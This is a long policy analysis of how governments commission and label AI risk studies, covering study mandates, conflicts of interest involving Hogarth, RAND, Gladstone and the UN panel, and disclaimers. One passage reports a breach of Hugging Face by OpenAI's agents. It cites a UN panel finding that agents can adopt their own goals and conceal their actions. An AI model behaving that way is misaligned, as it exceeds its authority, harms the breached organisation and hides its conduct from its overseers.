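The two international panels work from existing research, so they can't settle a disagreement by running a test. The taskforce could run tests, but only on models it could get access to.

The rules for Bengio's report handle weak evidence sensibly. Because the field moves quickly, the writers can cite work that has not been peer reviewed if it is high quality and they acknowledge its limitations. They must also state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. A similar rule would have helped Gladstone by requiring it to state, beside its estimate of a 4% to 20% chance of disaster, that the estimate came from five to ten people.

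Bengio's team met the first of its two 2024 deadlines and missed the second by about a month. The mandate was also short, and was already close to its end in August 2024, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper published that month.

The UN General Assembly tied its panel's annual report to a meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives the report a guaranteed audience but a fixed deadline. The wording on shorter publications is less careful. The panel's output is "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report including thematic briefs", which could mean that the briefs belong inside the annual report. The panel published its September brief on the Hugging Face breach separately, which was the useful choice, but a hostile government could argue that the panel had exceeded its mandate.

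A sponsor can catch this kind of ambiguity with little effort by letting outsiders question a draft. For its 2024 notice on protecting AI developers, the U.S. Department of State took written questions until 19 April and promised official answers by 24 April, more than five weeks before applications closed.

### Whether authors should recommend policy

The rules for the International AI Safety Report contain the strictest ban on recommendations, stating that reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". The 2026 edition is slightly less strict, stating only that it makes no "specific" recommendations.

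The language changed during the UN negotiations. A February 2025 paper described assessments that could "inform evidence-based policy decisions" (United Nations, 2025). By June, the draft contained the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" (United Nations, 2025), which governments kept in the final resolution.

A "non-prescriptive" study can still describe what a policy goal would require. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar principle. In 2018 it reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, but it didn't tell governments to adopt the 1.5°C goal.

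One reason to bar recommendations from a report is that more governments can then accept the text. A government that opposes licensing can support a finding about cyberattacks if the report doesn't also recommend licensing. *International AI safety report 2026*, an Australian government web page presenting the report's findings, says the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

The other reason is limited expertise. A machine learning researcher may know how easily an attacker can defeat a safeguard, but not whether a licensing agency would survive a court challenge or what it would cost to run. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that some of their recommendations might be flawed and wrote that specialists should check them.

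Critics of the ban can reply that authors still make judgements when they choose what to emphasise. Bengio and colleagues covered eight risks in 2026 and gave the most space to loss of control, at about eight pages, compared with five for effects on the labour market. That choice is defensible, since losing control of an AI system could be catastrophic, but they did not base the page counts on any measurement. They also wrote about 50 pages on managing risks, nearly as many as on the risks themselves.

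Some readers treat that material as advice. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that it "highlights practical approaches", citing model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if its model reaches a given level of ability.

A ban also leaves officials to work out the policy themselves. A large ministry with its own specialists can do this, but the UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Those countries will find it hardest to turn a neutral summary into a decision.

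### One finding in three reports

All three reports warn that governments may act too late, so this finding is a good test of both arguments.

- Harris and colleagues wrote that AI was developing so fast that "an ordinary policymaking process could be overtaken by events". They went straight on to propose temporary rules for developers.
- Bengio and colleagues presented it as the "evidence dilemma" and did not choose between acting early and waiting.
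- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI introduced its preliminary report with a warning that clear evidence may come too late to be of use. It didn't propose a remedy either.

The finding partly supports the argument about acceptance. The UN panel's members broadly agreed on a report containing it, and it is hard to imagine them also agreeing on Gladstone's temporary rules. But the ban on prescription did not win over the United States. According to the Inquirer, Lovelace, speaking for the US, said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The US also complained about how the UN had chosen the members. A ban can reassure a government that dislikes a particular policy, but it won't help much if the government rejects the body itself.

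The argument about expertise is stronger. People who study AI are well placed to judge how quickly models improve and how slowly evidence about them arrives. Deciding what to do about that gap takes other skills, and Gladstone's proposals drew attention away from its finding. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the proposed limits on computing power, but in *On the Gladstone Report* he praised Gladstone for offering a concrete and detailed plan. Readers could say exactly what was wrong with it, which is much harder with a general warning.

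The objection about emphasis is the strongest of the four. Bengio and colleagues describe the downsides of both acting early and waiting, while the UN panel's introduction describes only the downsides of waiting. Bengio helped lead both groups, and neither was allowed to prescribe policy. A minister who read only the UN version could reasonably conclude that the panel wanted early action, so the ban on prescribing policy made the judgement harder to see but did not remove it.

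The finding also leaves officials with several quite different options. They could pass rules with an expiry date, or agree now on measures that take effect once tests reveal a particular capability. They could also spend more to get evidence sooner. A panel could compare these options without recommending one.

International panels should probably keep the ban on recommendations, because they need support from governments that disagree about policy, but they should set out options and what each would require. A single government has less reason for a ban, since it can reject advice it doesn't like. It should still get the findings first and the recommendations in a separate document, so that a dispute over the recommendations doesn't undermine the findings.

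### A model mandate

This version is for a national ministry that wants a study within a year. An international panel could also use it if it removed the last sentence of clause 5.

1. *The study will inform a named decision by a named office, due on a stated date.* Without this, the authors may write a plan for institutions that the sponsor doesn't control, as Gladstone did.
2. *It covers the harms listed here. The authors will briefly note any serious risk they find outside the list.* A fixed scope keeps the work manageable, and the second sentence stops an exclusion from hiding something important.
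3. *The authors may use published research, new tests and interviews. They will give the source and limitations of every estimate, and the number of people behind any survey figure.* This guards against a striking percentage that rests on a handful of conversations.
4. *For each main finding, they will state their confidence, any disagreement among experts and what evidence would change their minds.* Otherwise "more research is needed" can remain the answer for years.
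5. *They will compare at least three responses, including no new action, with the costs of acting early and of waiting. Any recommendations will go in a separate document.* The comparison brings the authors' judgements into the open and gives officials something to work with.
6. *The authors may report that only an expensive or unpopular measure would work.* This protects them from a sponsor that has already decided what kind of answer it wants.
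7. *Interim findings are due after four months and the final text six weeks before the decision. The first page will give the date of the latest evidence.* A late study is useless for the decision, and an undated one may describe models that have since been replaced.
8. *The sponsor will put any change to this mandate in writing and publish it with the study.* Readers can then see when the question changed and who changed it, which was hard to do with the UK taskforce in 2023.

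## Checking conflicts of interest

Few people may trust a report if its authors seem to gain from a particular answer, even if the sponsor wrote a careful mandate. The best time to check for conflicts of interest is before the work starts, when the sponsor can still choose someone else. The British government checked in 2023 but took sixteen months to publish a full account. The UN panel issued its first report without any declarations of its members' interests.

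### Three objections that critics mix up

The most obvious worry is money from AI companies, including salaries, shares, grants and free computing power. An author who owns shares in a developer has a reason to play down a danger that could lead to restrictions. But company money can also bias an author towards stricter rules, which a large developer can afford to comply with and a small rival may not be able to. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

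Money from donors who fear AI raises a different problem. These donors don't profit from an alarming report, so checking shareholdings won't reveal the tie. They mostly influence who gets hired and what those people study. A foundation that worries about human extinction will tend to fund people who already think extinction is worth studying.

Authors may also depend on the government for their next contract, which gives them a reason to write the report it wants. The bureau that hired Gladstone was deciding whether to take on AI as a new responsibility, so it may have welcomed an alarming report. An administration that dislikes regulation would prefer a reassuring one.

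It helps to know which of these conflicts a critic means, because a good answer to one can be irrelevant to another. If a report criticises OpenAI harshly, that is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's money didn't shape it, but it doesn't rule out the influence of a donor who fears AI and might welcome the criticism.

### The controls and their gaps

Disclosure is the least burdensome control. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that international bodies practise it very differently. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's disclosure form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, while the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

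Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and the public sees only what the sponsor chooses to publish. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised the Prime Minister on AI and joined the AI Safety Institute's advisory board in November 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund* reports that the department left some of his AI interests out of that register. The department replied that he had declared all relevant interests to it in full. Both statements can be true, but anyone relying on the register would have missed the omitted interests.

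Recusal means stepping out of particular decisions. It works well when the conflict is narrow, such as one over which company gets a contract, and badly when it affects most of the job. Clifford, for example, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds a lot of AI research, and accepted a job at Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials learned on 31 July of Clifford's plan to take a role at Anthropic while staying at ARIA, and spent August agreeing measures that would let him do both. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. The news became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether any conflict was too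 big for recusal to solve (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he didn't want his new role to distract from ARIA's work.

The arrangement had lasted four days after becoming public. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November under tighter terms, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and fortnightly reports to the department. He also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts, but he didn't name any circumstances in which recusal would be insufficient. One fairly obvious example is a chair who would have to recuse themselves whenever the main subject came up.

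Selling a holding removes the financial gain but not friendships, convictions or the hope of a later job. Shares in a private company can also take months to sell.

An even stricter approach is to exclude people with conflicts of interest, as the EU's scientific panel does by barring anyone who works for an AI provider. But the panel could still include a researcher whose whole salary comes from a foundation worried about AI, or one who joins a developer soon after leaving the panel.

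A sponsor can also accept that the authors have ties and try to balance those ties, but it is hard to decide which ones to balance. The UN allows no more than two panel members from one country or employer, but all forty members could still share the same donors. Balance also has less effect when one person has the final say, as the chair of the International AI Safety Report does.

### The State Department's procedure

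The U.S. Department of State's *Standard Terms and Conditions for Federal Awards* (2020) set out a procedure that other sponsors could easily adapt.

1. The recipient of an award keeps written standards of conduct. They cover both its employees who handle contracts and conflicts of the organisation as a whole.
2. When it discovers a conflict, it has ten calendar days to tell the grants officer, the official responsible for the award, and to say how it plans to resolve the problem.
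3. The officer has thirty calendar days from that notice to decide whether the plan works, unless the officer tells the recipient that the decision needs longer.
4. Until the officer decides, the recipient can't ask for payment of the affected costs.
5. If the recipient fails to disclose a conflict, the department may refuse to cover costs.

In a hypothetical case, a firm learns on 1 March that the subcontractor running its expert workshops owns shares in an AI developer. The firm must notify the officer by 11 March, and it might offer to replace the subcontractor for any workshop about that developer. The officer should decide by 10 April. In the meantime, the firm can charge for its other research but not for the $20,000 workshop contract.

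The payment rule is the cleverest part because it gives the firm a reason to report a conflict quickly and propose a sensible remedy. It could also tempt a small firm with little cash not to look hard for conflicts. Forty days is about a tenth of the time Gladstone spent on its study, so a conflict found in the last month may still be unresolved when the report is due.

The procedure's main weakness is its scope. The federal rule behind it governs how recipients buy goods and services, and typically applies to an employee who steers a subcontract to a relative. The terms don't define a conflict of interest, so it is unclear whether an author would have to disclose a donor, a strong public position or a planned job. They also don't require anyone to publish the disclosure. A separate clause bars recipients from using federal money to lobby for the award, but it doesn't stop an author from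 campaigning for a new AI law with private money.

A sponsor borrowing these terms should therefore add a list of which interests count, including shares, salaries, grants and donors over the past three years, and any job or fundraising the author plans for the year after delivery.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

When Hogarth became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, he had invested in four companies directly within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. The post was unpaid, and he remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund. The UK government said in June 2023 that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. It also said measures to deal with each conflict would apply from the start of his role.

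The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Hogarth about this on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that he and Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, had gone through every investment he had made. He called the sales "reasonably expensive" and welcomed scrutiny, but gave their commercial side as a reason to wait until they were finished before publishing the details. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, told him that publishing would protect him as much as anybody. Stability AI's head of public policy was a witness at the same session.

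Stowell then wrote to the department. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures but that it was too commercially sensitive to publish. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, which suggests that some were unfinished four months after Hogarth started. She offered to meet Stowell to discuss the details.

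The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the public a proper account in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, first published on 18 October 2024. Hogarth had sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as his stake in Faculty, an AI company that officials considered out of scope. He had arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. He also promised not to share confidential information with his outside interests.

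The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of what they were worth when the sale went through. He could not profit from Anthropic's later growth, so he had no financial reason to treat the company leniently.

These were good measures, and publishing them late did more harm than any flaw in them. Throughout the Bletchley summit and the institute's first year of testing, outsiders could not check the measures and had to trust the department. Commercial sensitivity is a reason to withhold a price, but not the names of four companies. The register still omits the dates and sizes of sales, and the promise of confidentiality depends on trust, as it must for anyone who works in government and venture capital at the same time.

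### NIST, RAND and the donors

In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the new US AI Safety Institute. NIST officials had briefed committee staff on 2 November, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The lawmakers insisted that "scientific merit and transparency must remain a top priority", according to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). They also complained of "significant disagreement" among experts over how to define and measure AI safety, AIPressRoom reported.

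The lawmakers named no recipients, but two people with knowledge of the plan said RAND was one, according to another copy of the story, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on biological risks as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions.

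The lawmakers complained about scientific quality and the lack of open competition, but the headlines were about RAND's donors. An open competition would have dealt with much of the lawmakers' complaint but not the concern about donors, since RAND could have won fairly with the same donors.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats advanced AI as one of its main concerns, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. That October it gave another $10.5 million, which paid for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, among other things, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a later gift of $6 million to a single centre, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million more in May 2025. The four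 gifts total $24.5 million, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend each of them.

That discretion means the foundation didn't order particular findings. It also makes the money hard to trace to a particular study. RAND says in *How We're Funded* that it has more than 380 funders, that governments and other public or non-profit bodies sponsor most of its research, and that its work is free of "commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever pays. No organisation can really certify that about itself. A better defence is RAND's 2024 study of catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security, in which RAND declined to put a probability on an AI catastrophe. That would have disappointed a donor who wanted an alarming result, although this study was a government commission and not one of the donor's projects.

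RAND's part in the executive order is harder to dismiss. In a 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that RAND had apparently played an "outsized role" in drafting the order, which he alleged protected established AI companies. A RAND spokesperson had said that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes another reply, that RAND's purpose is to research important subjects and share that research.

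Advising the White House isn't improper, and it is most of what RAND exists to do. The problem arises if an organisation helps write an order and then gets money from an agency carrying it out. Gladstone's founders were in a similar position when they briefed the State Department on a risk and then won the award to study it. In RAND's case, NIST could have dealt with the problem by publishing what RAND had contributed to the order before inviting bids.

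The donor money was also linked to company money. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, owned a stake in Anthropic that had reportedly grown to about $500 million. He transferred it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He no longer gains personally, but the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied" with legal and ethics rules. That is a fair reply to a charge of breaking the rules, but it doesn't address the complaint that the rules barely cover donors.

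### Gladstone's next steps

Mark Beall was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024. When the firm's report came out that March with his name on it, he had left to run Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't donate to candidates). The super PAC launched on the same day as the report. Beall told VentureBeat that he had secured initial funding and planned to raise millions of dollars. He praised the report, added "now, the real work begins", and called on Congress to pass a first AI law.

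Jeremie Harris replied that the super PAC was entirely independent and that Gladstone had no say in the timing of its launch. He said the State Department had asked the firm to be "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". The firm had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in the result.

There is no evidence that Beall changed the report to help his fundraising, and he had publicly argued for urgent safeguards before it appeared. But a committee that launches with money already in hand needs some planning, so the preparations probably overlapped with the last weeks of work on the report. The report should have included a sentence saying that a co-author was about to raise money for a cause the report would help, so that readers didn't have to learn this from a journalist.

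Harris's answer covers companies and donors but not the government, which was Gladstone's customer. In June 2025, Gladstone won an Air Force contract to modernise flight testing with AI, according to Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence*. The contract has a ceiling of $5 million, twenty times the maximum cost of the State Department's study, and the Air Force had committed $570,000. Only one firm made an offer. Federal Compass also describes Gladstone's federal work as mainly training for the Air Force.

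The contract doesn't look like a reward, since it came from another department more than a year later and was for different work. But it shows how much a cheap first study can be worth to a small firm, and why such a firm might hesitate to annoy officials.

### The UN panel and its funders

UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" from the UN's independent panel on AI, Euronews (2026) reported. Its members include Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft lab, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Ukraine called the Russian member's job at a bank a potential conflict of interest, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

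The panel's funding was uncertain from the beginning. According to a United Nations transcript, a journalist asked Guterres how a UN that was running out of money would support the panel, and he answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities" for finding funds. The panel later thanked several donors, including the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from technology wealth.

Tucker and colleagues objected that the report gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations by individual members, though they said this was not evidence of capture. They also suspected that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophe because of the research interests of its most prominent members. Disclosing shareholdings would not fix this, because the concern is about members' convictions. Their remedies include a standing conflict-of-interest committee, rules on recusal, and pooled funding so that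 no donor's money pays for a particular report. The article itself disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel and that the publisher had received money from the Omidyar Network.

On 25 September 2026, Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. One such tie has been public since 2025. Yoshua Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that began with money from Open Philanthropy and from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity.

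Four days before the article, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published its brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. These findings are hard to read as a favour to OpenAI, but they are close to what donors like Tallinn have been warning about for years, so they don't remove the suspicion that donors' concerns helped set the panel's priorities. The brief might still be entirely right, but the UN would find it much easier to defend if its website already listed each member's funders.

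The table separates the three objections for each case.

| Case | AI company money | Donors worried about AI risk | Dependence on governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth | Shares in four companies within scope, since sold or stripped of personal gain | No gift at issue | Slight, as the post was unpaid |
| RAND | Indirect, through Moskovitz's former stake in Anthropic | $24.5 million in four gifts | Homeland Security contract worth up to $495 million |
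| Gladstone | None, according to the firm | None, according to the firm; Beall then sought donors for his super PAC | State Department award, then an Air Force contract |
| UN panel | Some members work for technology companies | Supporters of some members' other work | Gifts from Germany, Japan and Spain |

The last column deserves more attention in RAND's case. The ceiling on that one government contract is about twenty times the total of the four gifts, but nearly all the criticism was about the gifts.

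### Whether untied experts are really so rare

Sponsors often defend themselves by saying that almost everyone who understands frontier AI has some tie to the industry. Stowell accepted this when she told Hogarth that a conflict was "inevitable" in a role like his and had to be managed.

The defence was strong for hands-on testing in 2023. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reports that some of the taskforce's first researchers had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind. Others came from Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Center for AI Safety, all of which Open Philanthropy had funded. A ban on money from AI companies or Open Philanthropy would have left the team almost empty.

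Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, disagreed that expertise was so scarce. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he felt "a little annoyed" by such claims, because he worked at the frontier and had been helping the government for seven years. He was right that officials had overlooked people. But his own post, the DeepMind Professorship of Machine Learning, is named after an AI company, which gives some support to the view he was disputing.

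The defence is much weaker for reviews of published research. More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 places, and they can't all have worked for AI companies or been funded by the same few donors. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists no frontier company among its writers' affiliations. A review also needs economists, lawyers and doctors, who are far less likely to have such ties.

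When experts are scarce, a sponsor can justify appointing someone with a conflict of interest, but should still disclose the conflict. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers study panels run by a network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. A sponsor can also give people with ties to developers a smaller role. A developer's employee can explain how its models behave or comment on a draft without chairing the panel or writing the chapter about the employer's products.

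### Evidence from medicine

The best measurements of how sponsors affect research come from drug trials. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 out of 100 studies without industry sponsorship reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

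The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed with their own results less often. For harmful side effects, the estimate was too uncertain to show a difference. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the gap, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who gets which treatment). A competent check of methods can therefore miss a bias, perhaps because the bias enters earlier, through the choice of question or comparison treatment.

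Applying the 1.34 to a government's AI report would be a mistake. Readers know in advance which result favours a drug company, but a ministry may want alarm, reassurance or just an answer. The review also compared industry funding with all other funding, including government money, so it could not measure bias from governments. It averaged a very large number of trials that measured similar things, whereas there are only a handful of commissioned AI studies and much of their content is judgement.

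Readers react to sponsors' names. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying both the quality of the trial and the stated funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a company as when it was the National Institutes of Health (odds ratio 0.52). Disclosing company funding lowered the doctors' trust in rigorous trials as much as in weak ones.

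Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to reveal this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, possibly because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough and made worse estimates.

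These experiments are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but their results don't apply directly to government studies of AI risk. The coin advisers had no reputation to lose, unlike a named author who may have to face a parliamentary committee. The doctors trusted the government as a funder, but that funder was a medical research agency, not a foreign ministry with a policy to defend. A commissioning official would learn more from an experiment that gave readers the same AI report under the name of a ministry, a foundation or an AI company.

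## Reviewing, labelling and disclaiming the report

Once there is a draft, the sponsor must decide who reads it, who can insist on changes, whose name goes on the cover and who publishes it. The wording on the cover should match those decisions. If officials have rewritten a chapter, for instance, a disclaimer attributing all the views to the authors would mislead readers.

### Reading the draft

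The U.S. Department of State's standard terms for awards, in force from 21 October 2020, leave the recipient in charge of the work. A recipient can ask officials for advice but remains responsible for how it uses that advice. Only the grants officer can change what the award requires. Under these terms, a weapons specialist who disliked a paragraph in Gladstone's draft could argue against it but couldn't order the firm to delete it. The award itself may have given officials more say, since the department had advertised a cooperative agreement.

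Officials can also put pressure on an author without asking for changes. The U.S. Department of State's October 2025 terms let it end or suspend an award that "no longer effectuates program goals or agency priorities", and give it sole discretion to decide when that is so. An author whose interim findings annoy officials could therefore lose the rest of the money, and would struggle to prove that the findings were the reason. A promise in the award not to do this might offer little protection, because the standard terms override an award's own provisions. These terms came too late to apply to Gladstone, but unless the department has replaced them, they should cover anyone who wins one of its 2026 awards on molecular models.

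According to its cover, Gladstone's study was "produced for review by" the State Department. If officials reviewed the finished text, they had two weeks before the firm put it online. They would have had to read about 25 pages every working day, which is possible but leaves hardly any time to argue about the contents. The published cover still has the delivery date, 26 February 2024, which suggests that little changed after delivery. Officials who wanted to influence the text had a better chance at the workshops Gladstone held while writing it.

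The International AI Safety Report had many more reviewers and kept a better public record of them. Besides the companies, civil society groups and government nominees, Bengio and colleagues name 71 informal reviewers. They don't list their employers, which would have been useful because some, such as the Google executive James Manyika, work for AI companies. The report also leaves out the reviewers' comments, so readers can't check whether a government or a company got a passage softened. Readers of IPCC reports can, because the IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts together with the authors' replies.

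Publishing the comments would add work for the secretariat and might make some reviewers less frank. But readers would most want to see the comments from companies whose products the report assesses, because those companies have a strong interest in its wording. A sponsor short of staff could start by publishing those.

### Where Gladstone's disclaimer came from

Gladstone's cover also carries a disclaimer that the authors' views "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government. The usual wording is "do not necessarily reflect", which leaves open whether the sponsor agrees. Without "necessarily", the disclaimer seems to mean that the sponsor disagrees.

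The U.S. Department of State's 2020 terms require every publication that comes out of an award to acknowledge the department's funding and state that the opinions, findings and conclusions "do not necessarily reflect" the department's own. Recipients must put the same disclaimer on brochures, flyers, posters and billboards, so it isn't a judgement on any particular text. The department kept the wording in its 2025 terms and added cooperative agreements to a sentence that had mentioned only grants.

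The 2020 terms, or a later revision, probably governed Gladstone's award, which seems to have started in January 2023. The terms apply to US companies as well as non-profits. But the public award data don't show which terms governed the award, and Gladstone's wording is much closer to a different agency's template.

That template is in USAID's *Graphic Standards Manual*, a design guide from what was then the US government's foreign aid agency. Contractors had to state on the cover that their report "was produced for review by" the agency, and to name who had prepared it. A second sentence, for the title page, addressed the authors' views.

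| | How the sponsor appears | What the text says about the authors' views |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of State terms, 2020 | As the funder | "do not necessarily reflect" |
| USAID manual | "produced for review by" | "do not necessarily reflect" |
| Cover of the study by Harris and colleagues, 2024 | "produced for review by" | "do not reflect" |

Gladstone's disclaimer follows USAID's almost word for word, but it names the State Department instead and adds a clause making the authors responsible for the contents. Somebody at the firm or in the department probably copied the wording from an earlier report.

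This doesn't explain the missing word, since both agencies' formulas include it. An official may have asked for a firmer version, but there is no evidence of that, and a copying error is at least as likely. The literal reading is also hard to believe, because it would mean the department disagreed even with tightening controls on advanced chips, although the US had announced major new chip controls in October 2022.

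More importantly, Gladstone's cover doesn't mention funding, which the department's terms require an author to acknowledge. The phrase "produced for review by" could also describe an unsolicited report. USAID (2024) used clearer wording in a later template for evaluations. In one short paragraph, an outside team had to state that the agency had requested the report and that it was "prepared independently" by the team, and to name the team's leader.

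### What the department told CNN

A standard disclaimer goes on the cover whatever the report says. The State Department decided separately to comment to CNN, after the findings had become news. An unnamed official confirmed to CNN's Egan that the department had commissioned the study, and said this was part of constantly assessing how AI fits its goal of protecting US interests. The official then stressed that the report did not represent the views of the US government.

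The department had not responded to several requests for comment from Time, which broke the story. At least one early copy of CNN's article also reports no response from the department, so the official probably spoke after the article first appeared. By then, headlines had used the phrase "extinction-level threat" alongside the department's name.

The statement shows more clearly than the cover how the department wanted people to see the study. The department was willing to be known as the sponsor but didn't want anyone to treat the recommendations as American policy. That was reasonable, since many of the recommendations were outside its powers. But the official, as quoted, didn't tell Egan which findings the department accepted or whether it planned to respond to them.

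White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson praised President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. The remarks Egan quotes do not mention Gladstone's proposals.

The official's words soon changed as other outlets repeated them. The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*, a reworded version of the CNN story, calls the official a "spokesperson" and says the report "does not necessarily reflect" the government's views. Whoever reworded the story added "necessarily", presumably out of habit. The person who prepared Gladstone's cover could just as easily have left the word out without meaning anything by it.

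The department could have been better prepared. Its standard terms require recipients to coordinate publicity with the sponsoring office, so if Gladstone followed them, officials knew when the report was coming out. They could have given every journalist the same two sentences on the first day, one about the department's role and one about when it would respond.

### The British versions

Gladstone's disclaimer separates the views of three authors from those of one sponsor, whereas the International AI Safety Report's covers all the supporting governments and even the chair, Yoshua Bengio. Bengio controls the report but doesn't have to agree with it, because it summarizes other people's research, and a fair summary will sometimes include a position that he thinks is wrong.

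The UK government's position is less clear. The report carries a research series number from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote one of its forewords. Narayan was "delighted to present" the report and called it "an essential tool" for policymakers. The disclaimer is correct that this doesn't commit the UK to every finding, but a reader could easily take the report for a British government publication.

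Forewords can cause smaller problems too. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the edition covers effects on labour markets, human autonomy and "concentration of power". It has sections on the first two but not the third. A sponsor that wants ministers to introduce a report should either ask the authors to check the forewords or publish them separately.

When officials write the study themselves, as they did with the three British papers of October 2023, the department can use a disclaimer to state that the paper isn't policy, but it can't attribute the findings to somebody else. That makes it harder for ministers to distance themselves from an awkward finding, which may be one reason governments like to use outside authors.

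The label on the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report is harder to defend. GOV.UK, the British government's website, published it as an "Independent report", but its author, Ian Hogarth, chaired the taskforce and was describing his own team's achievements. His name and position appear just below the label, so the connection wasn't hidden. Whoever chose the category may also have thought that an unpaid chair from outside the civil service counted as independent. But someone who sees only the label will assume that an outsider checked the taskforce's claims.

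The USAID template avoids this problem by giving different wording for external and internal evaluations. GOV.UK could have called Hogarth's text a progress report by the taskforce's chair. The word "independent" is more useful when a sponsor uses it only for studies by people who don't run what they are assessing, and explains what those people were independent of, as Bengio and colleagues do.

### Who the headlines credited

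Most people who heard about the Gladstone report never saw its cover, so headlines are a better guide than the cover to who the public thought issued the warning. Five web searches on 6 December 2026 found 16 distinct, usable news headlines about the report. Most of the articles date from March 2024, but several are undated. The count excludes a VentureBeat article because its original headline is uncertain.

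A headline went into the top row of this table if it presented the report or its warning as the government's own.

| The government's role in the headline | Number of headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the report or source of the warning | 6 | 38% |
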